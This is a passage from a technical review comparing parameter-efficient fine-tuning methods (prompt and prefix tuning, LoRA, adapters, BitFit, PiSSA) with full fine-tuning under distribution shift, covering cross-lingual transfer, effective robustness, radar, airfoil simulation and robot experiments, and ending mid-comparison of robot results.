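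Prompt tuning doesn't always transfer this well. In *Improving the Sample Efficiency of Prompt Tuning with Domain Adaptation*, Guo, Li and Yu (2022) trained prompts for T5-large (770 million parameters). Ordinary prompt tuning scored 65.7% from QQP to MRPC and 60.9% from MRPC to QQP, both below what a constant answer would achieve. They did not run full fine-tuning on this transfer, so it might have done just as badly. They also tried a training procedure that used unlabelled examples from the new domain and penalised the model for changing its answer when they slightly disturbed the input. This raised accuracy to 71.2% and 68.9%. The frozen model and the number of trained parameters were the same, so the gains of 5.5 and 8 points came from the training procedure alone. They were larger than the difference that the choice of method made in Lester and colleagues' paraphrase tests.

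In one case from the same experiments, a learned prompt made the model worse. T5-large with a trained prompt scored 88.9% on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. On CB, a different dataset for the same task, that prompt scored 47.6%, compared with 55.4% for the frozen model with only a written instruction. CB has only 56 test examples, so the gap is four or five answers. Still, a developer can't assume that a model keeps its zero-shot ability just because its weights are unchanged.

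### Understanding other languages

A multilingual model is pretrained on text in many languages. Developers can train it on a task in English and then use it in Swahili, without any Swahili examples of the task. Tu, Xiong and Zhou (2022), in *Prompt-Tuning Can Be Much Better Than Fine-Tuning on Cross-lingual Understanding*, tried this with XLM-R-large, a multilingual model with about 560 million parameters. They call their method prompt tuning, but they place trained vectors at every layer, which makes it prefix tuning. The vectors increased the model's parameter count by 0.1% to 0.3%.

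Prefix tuning had the higher average on all five of their tests, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Those averages include English, however. Tu and colleagues publish scores for each language on four of the tests, and averaging these separately for English and the other languages gives the following:

| Test | English, full fine-tuning | English, prefix tuning | Other languages, full fine-tuning | Other languages, prefix tuning |
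|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 88.2 | 88.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 95.4 | 95.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| XQuAD (question answering, F1) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 78.0 |
| TyDiQA (question answering, F1) | 72.6 | 74.5 | 69.8 | 71.1 |

Prefix tuning was also better in English. On the two question-answering datasets, it led by about as much in English as in the other languages, so most of its gain on those datasets comes from higher general accuracy rather than robustness to the change of language.

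Tu and colleagues give a more favourable account of the transfer gap, the drop in score from English to the average of the other languages. For PAWS-X they report a gap of 12.4 points with full fine-tuning and 8.7 with prefix tuning, but their scores for each language imply gaps of about 8.7 and 8.5. They don't explain the discrepancy. On XNLI the reported gaps of 10.2 and 9.7 match the scores for each language. Prefix tuning therefore narrows the transfer gap on some tests, but only by around half a point.

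They also measured how far training moved the model's representations of sentences, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After full fine-tuning on English paraphrases, the representations had a similarity of only 0.15 to 0.27 to those of the original model, depending on the language, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 after prefix tuning. Full fine-tuning thus changed the representations far more, as Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion would suggest. But it changed the representations of Korean and Japanese sentences more than those of English ones, the opposite of what their linear model would predict.

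Changing the representations more did not necessarily make them worse. After full fine-tuning, the average similarity was 0.90 between an English sentence and its German translation and 0.13 between unrelated sentences. After prefix tuning, these values were 0.98 and 0.88. Both methods kept translations close together, but full fine-tuning separated them more clearly from unrelated sentences. Tu and colleagues argue that prefix tuning nevertheless learns a classifier that works across languages, because the boundary between paraphrases and non-paraphrases lay in nearly the same place for four languages. However, they drew those boundaries on a two-dimensional plot of the representations, which can distort how they are arranged in the full space.

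The ranking also depends on the model. In preliminary runs with mBERT, a smaller multilingual model, prefix tuning did slightly worse than full fine-tuning in English and only matched it over all languages. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with prompt tuning on mT5, a multilingual version of T5, and full fine-tuning was typically better on tests of this kind. Prompt tuning caught up in English at the largest size and did better in some other languages. Vu, Barua and colleagues used trained vectors only at the input, and mT5 generates its answers as text while XLM-R doesn't. Either difference could explain why the two papers' results differ.

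### Writing in other languages

Vu and colleagues found a much larger advantage for prompt tuning when the model had to generate text. They trained mT5 models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters to summarise English articles. They then tested the models on articles in other languages, each to be summarised in its own language, and scored the summaries by their overlap with reference summaries.

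In English, prompt tuning was far behind full fine-tuning even at 13 billion parameters. In Thai, at the same size, prompt tuning scored 37.4 and full fine-tuning 30.1. In general, prompt tuning did better when the model was large and the new language was distant from English, especially if it used a different script, although Chinese was an exception. Prompt tuning was therefore clearly worse in-distribution but better after a big enough shift, and an average over all languages could easily hide this.

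The main cause was that the models lapsed into English, an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier ability when it is trained on something new. Given Russian articles, the smallest model wrote in Russian 0% of the time after full fine-tuning and 10.1% after prompt tuning. The largest did so 57.5% and 84.4% of the time, respectively. Most of the damage from full fine-tuning had happened by the time Vu and colleagues first saved the model, after 5,000 of 100,000 training steps. With prompt tuning, unwanted English increased gradually during training.

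Vu and colleagues varied the length of the prompt to test the effect of the number of trained parameters within a single method. With the 13-billion-parameter model, lengthening the prompt from one vector to ten raised the quality score for Thai summaries by 4.8 points, even though the model wrote Thai less often. Lengthening it from ten to a hundred lowered both the score and how often the model wrote Thai. Training a longer prompt fitted the model better to the summarising task but also made it more likely to write in English. These results are more direct evidence that training fewer parameters can limit forgetting than a comparison of prompt tuning with full fine-tuning, since those methods differ in much besides their number of trained parameters.

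Two features of the design may have helped prompt tuning. Before training the prompts, Vu and colleagues trained mT5 for another 100,000 steps to continue text in all its languages, and they describe no such step for full fine-tuning. This extra training could matter a lot, since the failure being studied is losing the ability to write those languages. They also used 250 validation examples in the target language to pick the best checkpoint of each model. This helps a method whose output gets worse with further training, as prompt tuning's did, but a developer with no labelled examples in the language couldn't choose a checkpoint this way.

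Freezing the weights is one defence against forgetting, and changing the training data is another. Vu and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting by replacing 1% of the English training data with a task of restoring missing words in multilingual text. Both methods still fell well short of a model trained on summaries in every language, which scored 5.8 points above the best English-trained result in Vietnamese and 12.8 points above it in Thai.

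### LoRA in newer language models

For today's large language models LoRA is a more common choice than prompts. Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, compared it with full fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, both of which their developers had already trained to follow instructions. They used LoRA ranks of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, and the same learning rate for every method. The training sets were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical exams). The table gives accuracy on test questions from the same dataset:

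| Model | Dataset | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, worst to best rank | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | MMLU | 37.0% | 57.2–57.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | GSM8K | 81.7% | 65.4–71.1% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | MedMCQA | 45.5% | 50.8–51.9% | 49.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | MMLU | 31.2% | 65.5–66.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | GSM8K | 58.3% | 66.9–75.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | MedMCQA | 11.3% | 21.2–32.1% | 27.7% |

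LoRA beat full fine-tuning at every rank in four of the six rows. Rank made almost no difference on MMLU, even though the largest update had sixteen times as many parameters as the smallest. It mattered more in mathematics, where rank 64 was best for both models. For Qwen on the medical questions, accuracy fluctuated as the rank increased, and full fine-tuning beat LoRA at four of the five ranks.

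Llama 3.1's results on GSM8K reverse those Liu and colleagues reported for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where full fine-tuning led by seven points. Llama 2 was poor at such problems and had much room to improve, whereas Llama 3.1 already solved 82% of them and every kind of fine-tuning made it worse. A method that changes the model less has an advantage when training mostly does damage.

These are all in-distribution results. For other domains, Rathore and colleagues compare LoRA only with the model before fine-tuning, so their experiments don't establish whether LoRA generalises better than full fine-tuning. They do show that transfer can be erratic. LoRA training on medical questions raised Llama's accuracy on legal questions from 34.3% to 58.2% but lowered its accuracy on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, from 31.2% to 21.0%. Training on GSM8K lowered Llama's MathQA accuracy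 to 22.3% but raised Qwen's from 26.0% to 32.7%.

Some of the gains probably reflect the format of the answers. Rathore and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, so a model could raise its score by learning how to present answers as well as how to find them. Qwen initially scored 11.3% on MedMCQA, well below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, so it must often have answered in the wrong form. Training on GSM8K raised this score to 26.6%, which is close to chance and therefore little evidence of medical knowledge. After training on medical questions, Qwen scored 77.5% on GSM8K, higher than any Qwen model trained on GSM8K itself.

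In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) studied LoRA on word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or a lender. LoRA improved accuracy in the training domain, but the improvement carried over poorly to other domains. The researchers traced this to new directions in the model's representations that separate the senses of a word. These directions arose in the middle layers, at the positions in the text that mattered most for the task. LoRA had thus added features fitted to the training domain, rather than only reweighting the pretrained model's features.

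This is evidence against the simple argument that freezing weights keeps a model's features general. It doesn't show that LoRA is worse than full fine-tuning, which can also create such directions. When Wang and colleagues concentrated LoRA's capacity in the layers they had identified and made two smaller changes, results improved both within and across domains with the same training budget. As with the prompts for T5-large, how well a PEFT method transfers can depend on how a developer applies it.

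### Reviews held by separate clients

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each one trains a copy on its own examples, and a central server averages the resulting parameters. PEFT helps because each organisation has to send far fewer parameters. In *The Risk of Federated Learning to Skew Fine-Tuning Features*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-base this way to label Amazon product reviews as positive, negative or neutral. They then tested it on deliberately difficult sentences (DynaSent), Twitter posts (SemEval) and film reviews (SST).

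They also varied how evenly the three labels were spread across the organisations. In the uneven condition, one organisation might hold mostly positive reviews and another mostly negative ones.

| Spread of labels | Method | Amazon (in-distribution) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly even | Full fine-tuning | 89.6% | 41.8% | 50.9% | 72.3% |
| Fairly even | BitFit | 89.0% | 45.1% | 49.4% | 73.0% |
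| Fairly even | LoRA | 89.5% | 42.0% | 49.1% | 72.2% |
| Fairly even | Prefix tuning | 89.0% | 42.7% | 48.7% | 73.9% |
| Fairly even | Adapters | 87.4% | 42.5% | 49.2% | 71.1% |
| Very uneven | Full fine-tuning | 90.8% | 37.9% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Very uneven | BitFit | 89.8% | 41.2% | 42.4% | 60.2% |
| Very uneven | LoRA | 86.8% | 33.5% | 36.6% | 43.2% |
| Very uneven | Prefix tuning | 84.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 37.4% |
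| Very uneven | Adapters | 84.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 37.4% |

With a fairly even spread, which is closest to ordinary training, the methods differ little and none is best in every case. An uneven spread hardly changes full fine-tuning's accuracy on Amazon reviews but lowers it by 12 points on film reviews, so measuring only in-distribution accuracy would miss the drop. BitFit's accuracy falls about as much but remains higher than full fine-tuning's on all three unfamiliar sources, by 3.3, 2.0 and 0.2 points.

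The other three PEFT methods probably collapsed because they failed to learn the task, not because they are sensitive to new domains. Prefix tuning and adapters have identical scores on all four datasets, and their 33.3% on DynaSent is what a model would get by giving every sentence the same label if the three labels were equally common. Most likely both models did this, and scored 84.4% on Amazon only because most of its reviews share one label. LoRA did only slightly better. Du and colleagues attribute the differences between PEFT methods partly to the number of trained parameters, since BitFit trains the fewest. But all four train around 1% of the model or less, and averaging conflicting updates may have stopped three of them from learning the task.

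## Large collections of models and effective robustness

A ranking of models by out-of-distribution accuracy alone tends to reflect their general ability. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, for example, prefix tuning led in English as well as in the other languages. A researcher can't tell from only two models how large a lead in other languages to expect from a given lead in English, but can estimate this from hundreds of models and then look for methods that do better than expected.

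### A straight line through many models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, on pairs of test sets. They plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy, and on many pairs the points fell close to a straight line. One pair was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2, a later imitation of it. Across 1,060 models, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in CIFAR-10.2 accuracy. For 162 models trained on satellite images and tested on images from later years, the figure was 98.4%.

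Old techniques such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as modern neural networks. Training for longer, adding data from the same source or changing the size of the model moved a model along the line but not off it. Distance from the line is therefore useful for comparing fine-tuning methods, because researchers rarely tune two methods equally well. A poor learning rate distorts a comparison of raw scores, but it doesn't change a model's distance from the line if it only moves the model down the line.

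The line is straight only after rescaling, because accuracy can't go above 100%. Miller and colleagues used the probit function (Φ⁻¹), the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Others use the very similar logit function, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. These values are different from the class scores that are also called logits. Both functions stretch the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75 on the logit scale, while a rise from 50% to 55% is only 0.20.

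Miller and colleagues also give a simple model of how such a line can arise. The inputs of two classes scatter around two centres, with equal random noise in every direction, and a linear classifier separates them. Its accuracy depends on how far apart the centres are in the direction it uses, divided by the noise. In the new domain, the difference between the centres becomes *a* times as large and the noise *c* times as large, which changes this ratio by the same factor for every classifier:

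Φ⁻¹(acc_out) ≈ (*a*/*c*) × Φ⁻¹(acc_in)

The new domain also moves the centres in a random direction. When the input has many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whichever direction a classifier uses, so the resulting error is small and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions.

This argument assumes that nothing in a classifier's training depended on the random direction. But pretraining data may contain information about that direction, in which case a pretrained model can lie above the line. If full fine-tuning destroys some of this information and freezing the weights preserves it, PEFT models should lie further above the line than fully fine-tuned ones.

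### Effective robustness

The distance from the line has a name. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

Here β(x) is the out-of-distribution accuracy that a baseline trend predicts for a model with in-distribution accuracy x. Taori and colleagues fitted the trend to 78 image classifiers that used no special technique for robustness. On the logit scale it is a straight line with slope w and intercept b:

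logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b

As an invented example, suppose that w = 0.9 and b = −0.6. Model A scores 90% in-distribution and 80% out-of-distribution. The logit of 0.90 is 2.20, so the trend predicts an out-of-distribution logit of 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.6 = 1.38, or 79.9% accuracy. Model A therefore lies on the trend. Model B scores 85% in-distribution and 76% out-of-distribution. The trend predicts 72.3% for it, so its effective robustness is 3.7 points.

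The drop in accuracy between the test sets would not show this difference, since A loses 10 points and B loses 9. But the trend predicts a loss of 10.1 points for A, at 90% accuracy, and 12.7 points for B, at 85%, so B loses much less than expected.

Model A is still the better choice for the new domain because it is 4 points more accurate there. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in out-of-distribution accuracy that a technique causes. The two measures can have opposite signs. Image classifiers trained on deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of small changes between video frames, but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than an ordinary ResNet-50.

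Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness left models on the trend when the new images were natural photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, though it didn't always help. One network trained on 11,000 classes instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above the trend, while another trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it.

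### Over 350 question-answering models

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied the same measure to language models, including PEFT models. They evaluated over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2. SQuAD was the in-distribution dataset, and every model that learned from examples used examples from SQuAD. The out-of-distribution score was the average F1 on 15 other datasets, with questions about texts such as Amazon reviews, news articles, film plots, school textbooks and medical papers. The baseline trend came from fully fine-tuned models.

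The models answered in one of two ways. In span prediction, a new output layer marks where the answer begins and ends in the passage. In what Awadalla and colleagues call prompt fine-tuning, the model writes out the answer using its pretrained output layer. Unlike prompt tuning, this method normally trains all the model's existing weights.

| Way of adapting the model | What training changes | Position relative to the trend |
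|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, span prediction | All weights and a new output layer | On it, by definition |
| The same, with 16 to 1,024 examples | All weights and a new output layer | Close to it |
| Adapters, prefix tuning, LoRA | A small set of parameters | Neither noticeably above nor below |
| RXF and FreeLB (full fine-tuning with small disturbances to the input) | All weights | No noticeable gain |
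| Prompt fine-tuning, with 16 to 1,024 examples | All weights | Above |
| In-context learning (one or four solved examples in the input) | Nothing | Well above |
| Zero-shot use | Nothing | Well above |

The PEFT result held for both answer formats and for several architectures and model sizes. Awadalla and colleagues trained the PEFT models for 10 or 15 passes through the data and the fully fine-tuned span-prediction models for two. If longer training moves language models along the trend, as it does image classifiers, this difference shouldn't affect the result much.

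Awadalla and colleagues present the PEFT result as a plot and a written judgement, without estimating the difference, so they could have missed an advantage of about a point. Chance is less likely to have hidden a large advantage. Most of the models were fine-tuned only once, but when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large six times with different random seeds, its average effective robustness hardly varied.

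In-context learning had higher effective robustness than full fine-tuning, but not higher raw accuracy. The best fully fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, and about the same on the out-of-distribution datasets. In-context learning had the higher effective robustness because it reached about the same out-of-distribution score from a lower score on SQuAD.

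When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples, scores on SQuAD rose with the number of examples while average effective robustness fell. They compare this with image models such as CLIP, which also lose effective robustness during fine-tuning. Effective robustness can fall even when out-of-distribution accuracy rises, if that accuracy rises more slowly than the trend predicts.

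This pattern weakens the simplest argument for PEFT, that training fewer parameters preserves robustness. Models whose weights stayed entirely frozen were well above the trend, but models with a few trained parameters fell on it. Training those few parameters on all of SQuAD seems to have specialised the models about as much as full fine-tuning did. These results don't show whether PEFT slows the decline in robustness when there are only a few examples, because Awadalla and colleagues varied the number of examples only for fully fine-tuned models.

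The format of the answer mattered more than the number of trained parameters. Prompt fine-tuning and span prediction both trained all the weights, yet prompt fine-tuning was more robust when there were few examples. Kumar and colleagues' theory may explain this, because span prediction starts with a random output layer and prompt fine-tuning doesn't, but Awadalla and colleagues didn't test that explanation. It is less clear whether prompt fine-tuning on the full training set was also more robust, because they describe it that way in one place but list only the version with few examples among the exceptions to the trend.

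Because of the format effect, researchers who compare LoRA on a text-generating model with full fine-tuning on a model with a span-prediction layer could also mistake a gain from the format for a gain from LoRA.

### LoRA on the same line

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adds some larger models. The study fully fine-tuned GPT and OPT models on SQuAD and used LoRA for three 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and its descendants Alpaca and Vicuna. It tested all of them on four of the 15 datasets that Awadalla and colleagues used, and every model lay on the same line.

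No model in this comparison received both treatments, so the effects of the method and the model family can't be separated. Probably neither made much difference, which agrees with Awadalla and colleagues' result for LoRA, but a benefit from LoRA could have cancelled out a weakness of the Llama family.

### The TextbookQA exception

Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning by 12.5 points on TextbookQA, which doesn't fit this pattern. Because the two methods matched on SQuAD, the whole gap counts as a difference in effective robustness, whatever the slope of the trend.

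The choice of test sets is a possible explanation, though the results on individual datasets seem to count against it. The 15 datasets include all six that Lester and colleagues used for question answering. If prompt tuning had the same leads and deficits on those six and no effect on the other nine, its average lead would be only 0.8 points, which would be hard to see on a plot of averages. But Awadalla and colleagues also plotted each dataset separately and found that most resembled the average. TextbookQA isn't among the three exceptions they describe, and a 12.5-point gap there for adapters, prefix tuning or LoRA would probably have stood out.

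Another possible explanation is the method itself, because Awadalla and colleagues didn't test prompt tuning. The closest method they tried was prefix tuning, which adds trained vectors at every layer and so can change the model's computation in more ways. In Vu and colleagues' experiments, very long prompts caused more forgetting than short ones, so prompt tuning may preserve something that methods with more trained parameters lose.

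Model size could also matter. Awadalla and colleagues found no strong relation between size and effective robustness among fully fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models. That result may not apply to prompt tuning, which works much better in large models, and Lester and colleagues may have used a T5 with as many as 11 billion parameters. Size may also matter when training data are scarce. GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, both with over a billion parameters, were more robust than the smaller models after prompt fine-tuning on a few examples. But they also had a different architecture from some of the smaller models, and Awadalla and colleagues don't determine whether size or architecture was responsible.

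The existing results can't distinguish between these explanations, but prompt tuning T5 at each size and testing it on all 15 datasets would.

### Dependence on the reference data

Effective robustness depends on which test set counts as in-distribution. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. They used ImageNetV2, an imitation of ImageNet's test set, as the new domain. When ImageNet was the in-distribution test set, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' trend. The ranking reversed when the in-distribution test set was drawn from YFCC instead.

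A model scores lower on a reference set that doesn't match its training data. The trend then predicts a lower score in the new domain, and the model's actual score there looks better by comparison. Shi and colleagues remove this effect by using two reference sets at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two sets, the trend becomes a plane:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

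Models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points with ImageNet as the only reference and zero with both references. For the YFCC models, the average fell from 2.6 points to 0.8.

This problem hardly affects the comparison between PEFT and full fine-tuning when both start from the same pretrained model and train on the same examples. It is more serious for zero-shot use. SQuAD isn't in-distribution for a model that never trained on it, so a zero-shot model may lie above the trend simply because it has no special skill at SQuAD. Miller and colleagues saw something similar when they applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without further training. These models lost less accuracy on the newer imitations of CIFAR-10 than models trained on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some, so the imitations must also have been harder.

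Using two reference sets is a remedy only if researchers know what data each model was trained on, and the developers of many large models keep that data private. Differences in pretraining may matter less for language models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports the surprising result that models with different pretraining text fell on one line, and suggests that the text collections were similar.

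### Shifts without a line

Some shifts have no clear trend from which to measure effective robustness. Camelyon17 is a set of images of breast tissue from different hospitals, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals in the training data had accuracies at a new hospital ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also disrupted the trend, and the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. Their simple model of the two classes predicts this closer fit.

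The trend can also bend. Scores on DROP, one of the 15 question-answering datasets, rose slowly until models reached an F1 of about 70 on SQuAD and quickly after that. A baseline fitted only to strong models would therefore predict the scores of weak ones poorly. Taori and colleagues found a sharper bend on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among stronger models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

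Training settings can also change a model's distance from the line. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during fine-tuning, also affected the relation. On such a shift, PEFT and full fine-tuning could appear to differ in robustness only because their settings differed.

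Better in-distribution performance can even go with worse out-of-distribution performance. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report several datasets where this happens in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with irrelevant input features can be enough to cause it. Choosing models by in-distribution score then misses those that perform best out of distribution. Awadalla and colleagues chose their PEFT models by F1 on SQuAD, as is common practice, so on a shift of this kind they would have missed the most robust ones.

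Checking whether accuracy follows a line normally requires knowing the correct answers in the new domain. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* avoids this by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow nearly the same line. However, the models must differ enough. Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times and changing only the order of the examples produced models that agreed too often on unfamiliar data. Starting each run from a different random output layer largely solved the problem.

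A good fit doesn't guarantee that the new domain was absent from the model's pretraining data. Shi and colleagues warn that large pretraining collections may overlap with the test sets, or at least contain similar material. The same risk applies to question answering, since several of the 15 datasets draw on Wikipedia, news sites and other public web pages. A PEFT model and a fully fine-tuned one with the same pretraining data may not retain the overlapping text equally well. If freezing the weights preserves more of the memorised text, that could raise PEFT's score on a supposedly unfamiliar dataset.

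## How the type of shift changes the ranking: sensors, simulations and images

An average over many test sets can hide the fact that a method does well on one kind of shift and badly on another. Some researchers have therefore varied how much of a single pretrained network they train and compared the results on different shifts. In one such experiment, on radar recordings, full fine-tuning beat a PEFT method by 4.6 points on one shift and lost to it by 36.0 points on another.

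### Radar recordings of human movement

A person's moving limbs change the frequency of the radar waves they reflect. An image network can learn to recognise walking, sitting down or falling from a plot of these frequencies over time. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-Supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift in Radar Micro-Doppler* (Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues, 2026) adapts DINOv3-S, a vision transformer with 21.6 million parameters pretrained on unlabelled photographs. Its PEFT method is PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that splits each pretrained matrix into its few strongest directions and a remainder, trains the first part as a product of two thin matrices, and freezes the remainder. PiSSA trained 3% of the parameters.

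For each shift, they fine-tuned the network on one set of recordings and then froze it. They fitted a new linear output layer on ten labelled examples per activity from the new domain and tested the result on data from other people. The output layer was therefore the only part trained on the new domain. The frozen network in the table skipped the fine-tuning.

| Test | Full fine-tuning | PiSSA | Frozen network |
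|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, Glasgow dataset | 94.0% | 92.8% | 86.4% |
| In-distribution, MAD dataset | 97.9% | 97.4% | 73.3% |
| New age group (trained on ages 21–44, tested on 45–98) | 82.1% | 77.5% | 64.7% |
| New viewing angle (trained on movement towards or away from the radar, tested on sideways movement) | 81.4% | 83.6% | 38.2% |
| New dataset (trained on Glasgow, tested on MAD) | 30.9% | 66.9% | 63.9% |

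On the new dataset, MAD, which had different radar hardware, people and surroundings, full fine-tuning scored barely more than the 29.4% that always giving the same answer would get. The same network scored 63.9% without any radar training, so fine-tuning on Glasgow had made its features much less useful for MAD. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of damage feature distortion. A fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 did almost as badly, at 33.1%.

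The frozen network scored low on the new viewing angle for a different reason. Radar detects only the part of a movement directed towards or away from it, so sideways movement produces a compressed pattern. The pretrained features did not separate the nine activities in this compressed form well enough for ten examples of each to suffice, and training on the other angles supplied much of what was missing. Features from an earlier layer might have worked better than those from the last one. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, a 2025 paper on image classifiers, attributes the better performance of such features under shift to their being less sensitive to it. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) also found that intermediate layers became more useful as images differed more from the pretraining data.

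PiSSA's 2.2-point lead over full fine-tuning when the viewing angle changed doesn't extend to every PEFT method. Ordinary LoRA, applied only to the attention layers of the same network, scored 80.5% on that test, slightly below full fine-tuning. On the new dataset LoRA scored 65.5%, so the large gap there isn't specific to PiSSA.

That gap may depend on the training settings. Chelouche and colleagues used one learning rate and 60 passes through the data for every fine-tuned model. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, a study of robot control, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each family of methods because a shared rate would put full fine-tuning at a disadvantage. A lower rate might have preserved more of DINOv3's features, though full fine-tuning clearly learned the Glasgow task.

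The three shifts also can't be cleanly ranked by severity, because the viewing-angle models were trained on MAD, which has more than eight times as many recordings as Glasgow. The age and dataset experiments are easier to compare because both used models trained on Glasgow and tested on five activities. The ranking reversed between these two experiments, with a swing of about 40 points.

### Simulated airflow over wings

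Neural surrogates are networks that approximate slow numerical simulations. Engineers use them to predict quantities such as the lift on a wing. Bhargav, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, pretrained a 22-million-parameter network on 254,909 simulated flows around one family of airfoils, or wing cross-sections. They then adapted it to a second family using 1,000 new simulations. In a second version of the task, the simulations also modelled where the flow turns from smooth to turbulent.

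Changing the airfoil family was a severe shift. Before adaptation, the network's average error in the lift coefficient was 0.495 on the new family, compared with 0.027 on unseen airfoils from the original family. The table gives the error after adaptation. The 1,000 simulations covered either a few airfoils under many flight conditions or many airfoils under about one condition each.

| What they trained | New family, few airfoils | New family, many airfoils | With turbulence change, few airfoils | With turbulence change, many airfoils |
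|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.0387 | 0.0329 | 0.0478 | 0.0421 |
| Decoder, the second half of the network (35%) | 0.0399 | 0.0358 | 0.0493 | 0.0479 |
| Adapters on a frozen network (5% extra parameters) | 0.0412 | 0.0353 | 0.0487 | 0.0464 |
| Normalisation layers and output layer (0.05%) | 0.0566 | 0.0478 | 0.0602 | 0.0602 |
| All weights, from a random start | 0.0537 | 0.0453 | 0.0605 | 0.0528 |

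Full fine-tuning had the lowest error in every column, but its lead over the adapters was small. In the first column, the adapters achieved 83% of full fine-tuning's improvement over a random start. They relied on the pretrained features, since the same adapters on a frozen random network had an error of 0.1117. Each entry comes from one sample of training data. In a separate check, the first-column error of full fine-tuning ranged from 0.0360 to 0.0394 when only the initialisation changed, a wider range than its 0.0025 lead.

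Training only the normalisation and output layers was no better than training from a random start. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) argues that how well training normalisation layers works depends on how well the training examples represent the new domain, rather than on how large the shift is. Bhargav and colleagues' results offer little support for this. Training examples that covered more airfoils reduced the error on the first task, but they helped training from a random start about as much, and they made no difference on the second task.

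Bhargav and colleagues fine-tuned on the new airfoil family itself, so their test airfoils, though new, came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data. Overwriting features that mattered only for the old family would therefore not lower full fine-tuning's score. In the radar experiment, by contrast, the network had to learn from one domain without losing features it would need in another.

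### The same robot in two scenes

Syed and colleagues' robot experiment includes both kinds of test. They adapted a 7.5-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements, using 20 demonstrations for each shift. They tested the arm 30 times in the same scene as the demonstrations and, without further training, 30 times in a second scene. The LoRA version has rank 32 in every linear layer.

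| Change | Full fine-tuning, adapted scene | LoRA, adapted scene | Full fine-tuning, second scene | LoRA, second scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and background | 25 | 22 | 9 | 16 |
| New objects | 24 | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Reworded instructions | 22 | 18 | 11 | 13 |
| New way of grasping | 11 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Several changes together | 24 | 22 | 9 | 12 |

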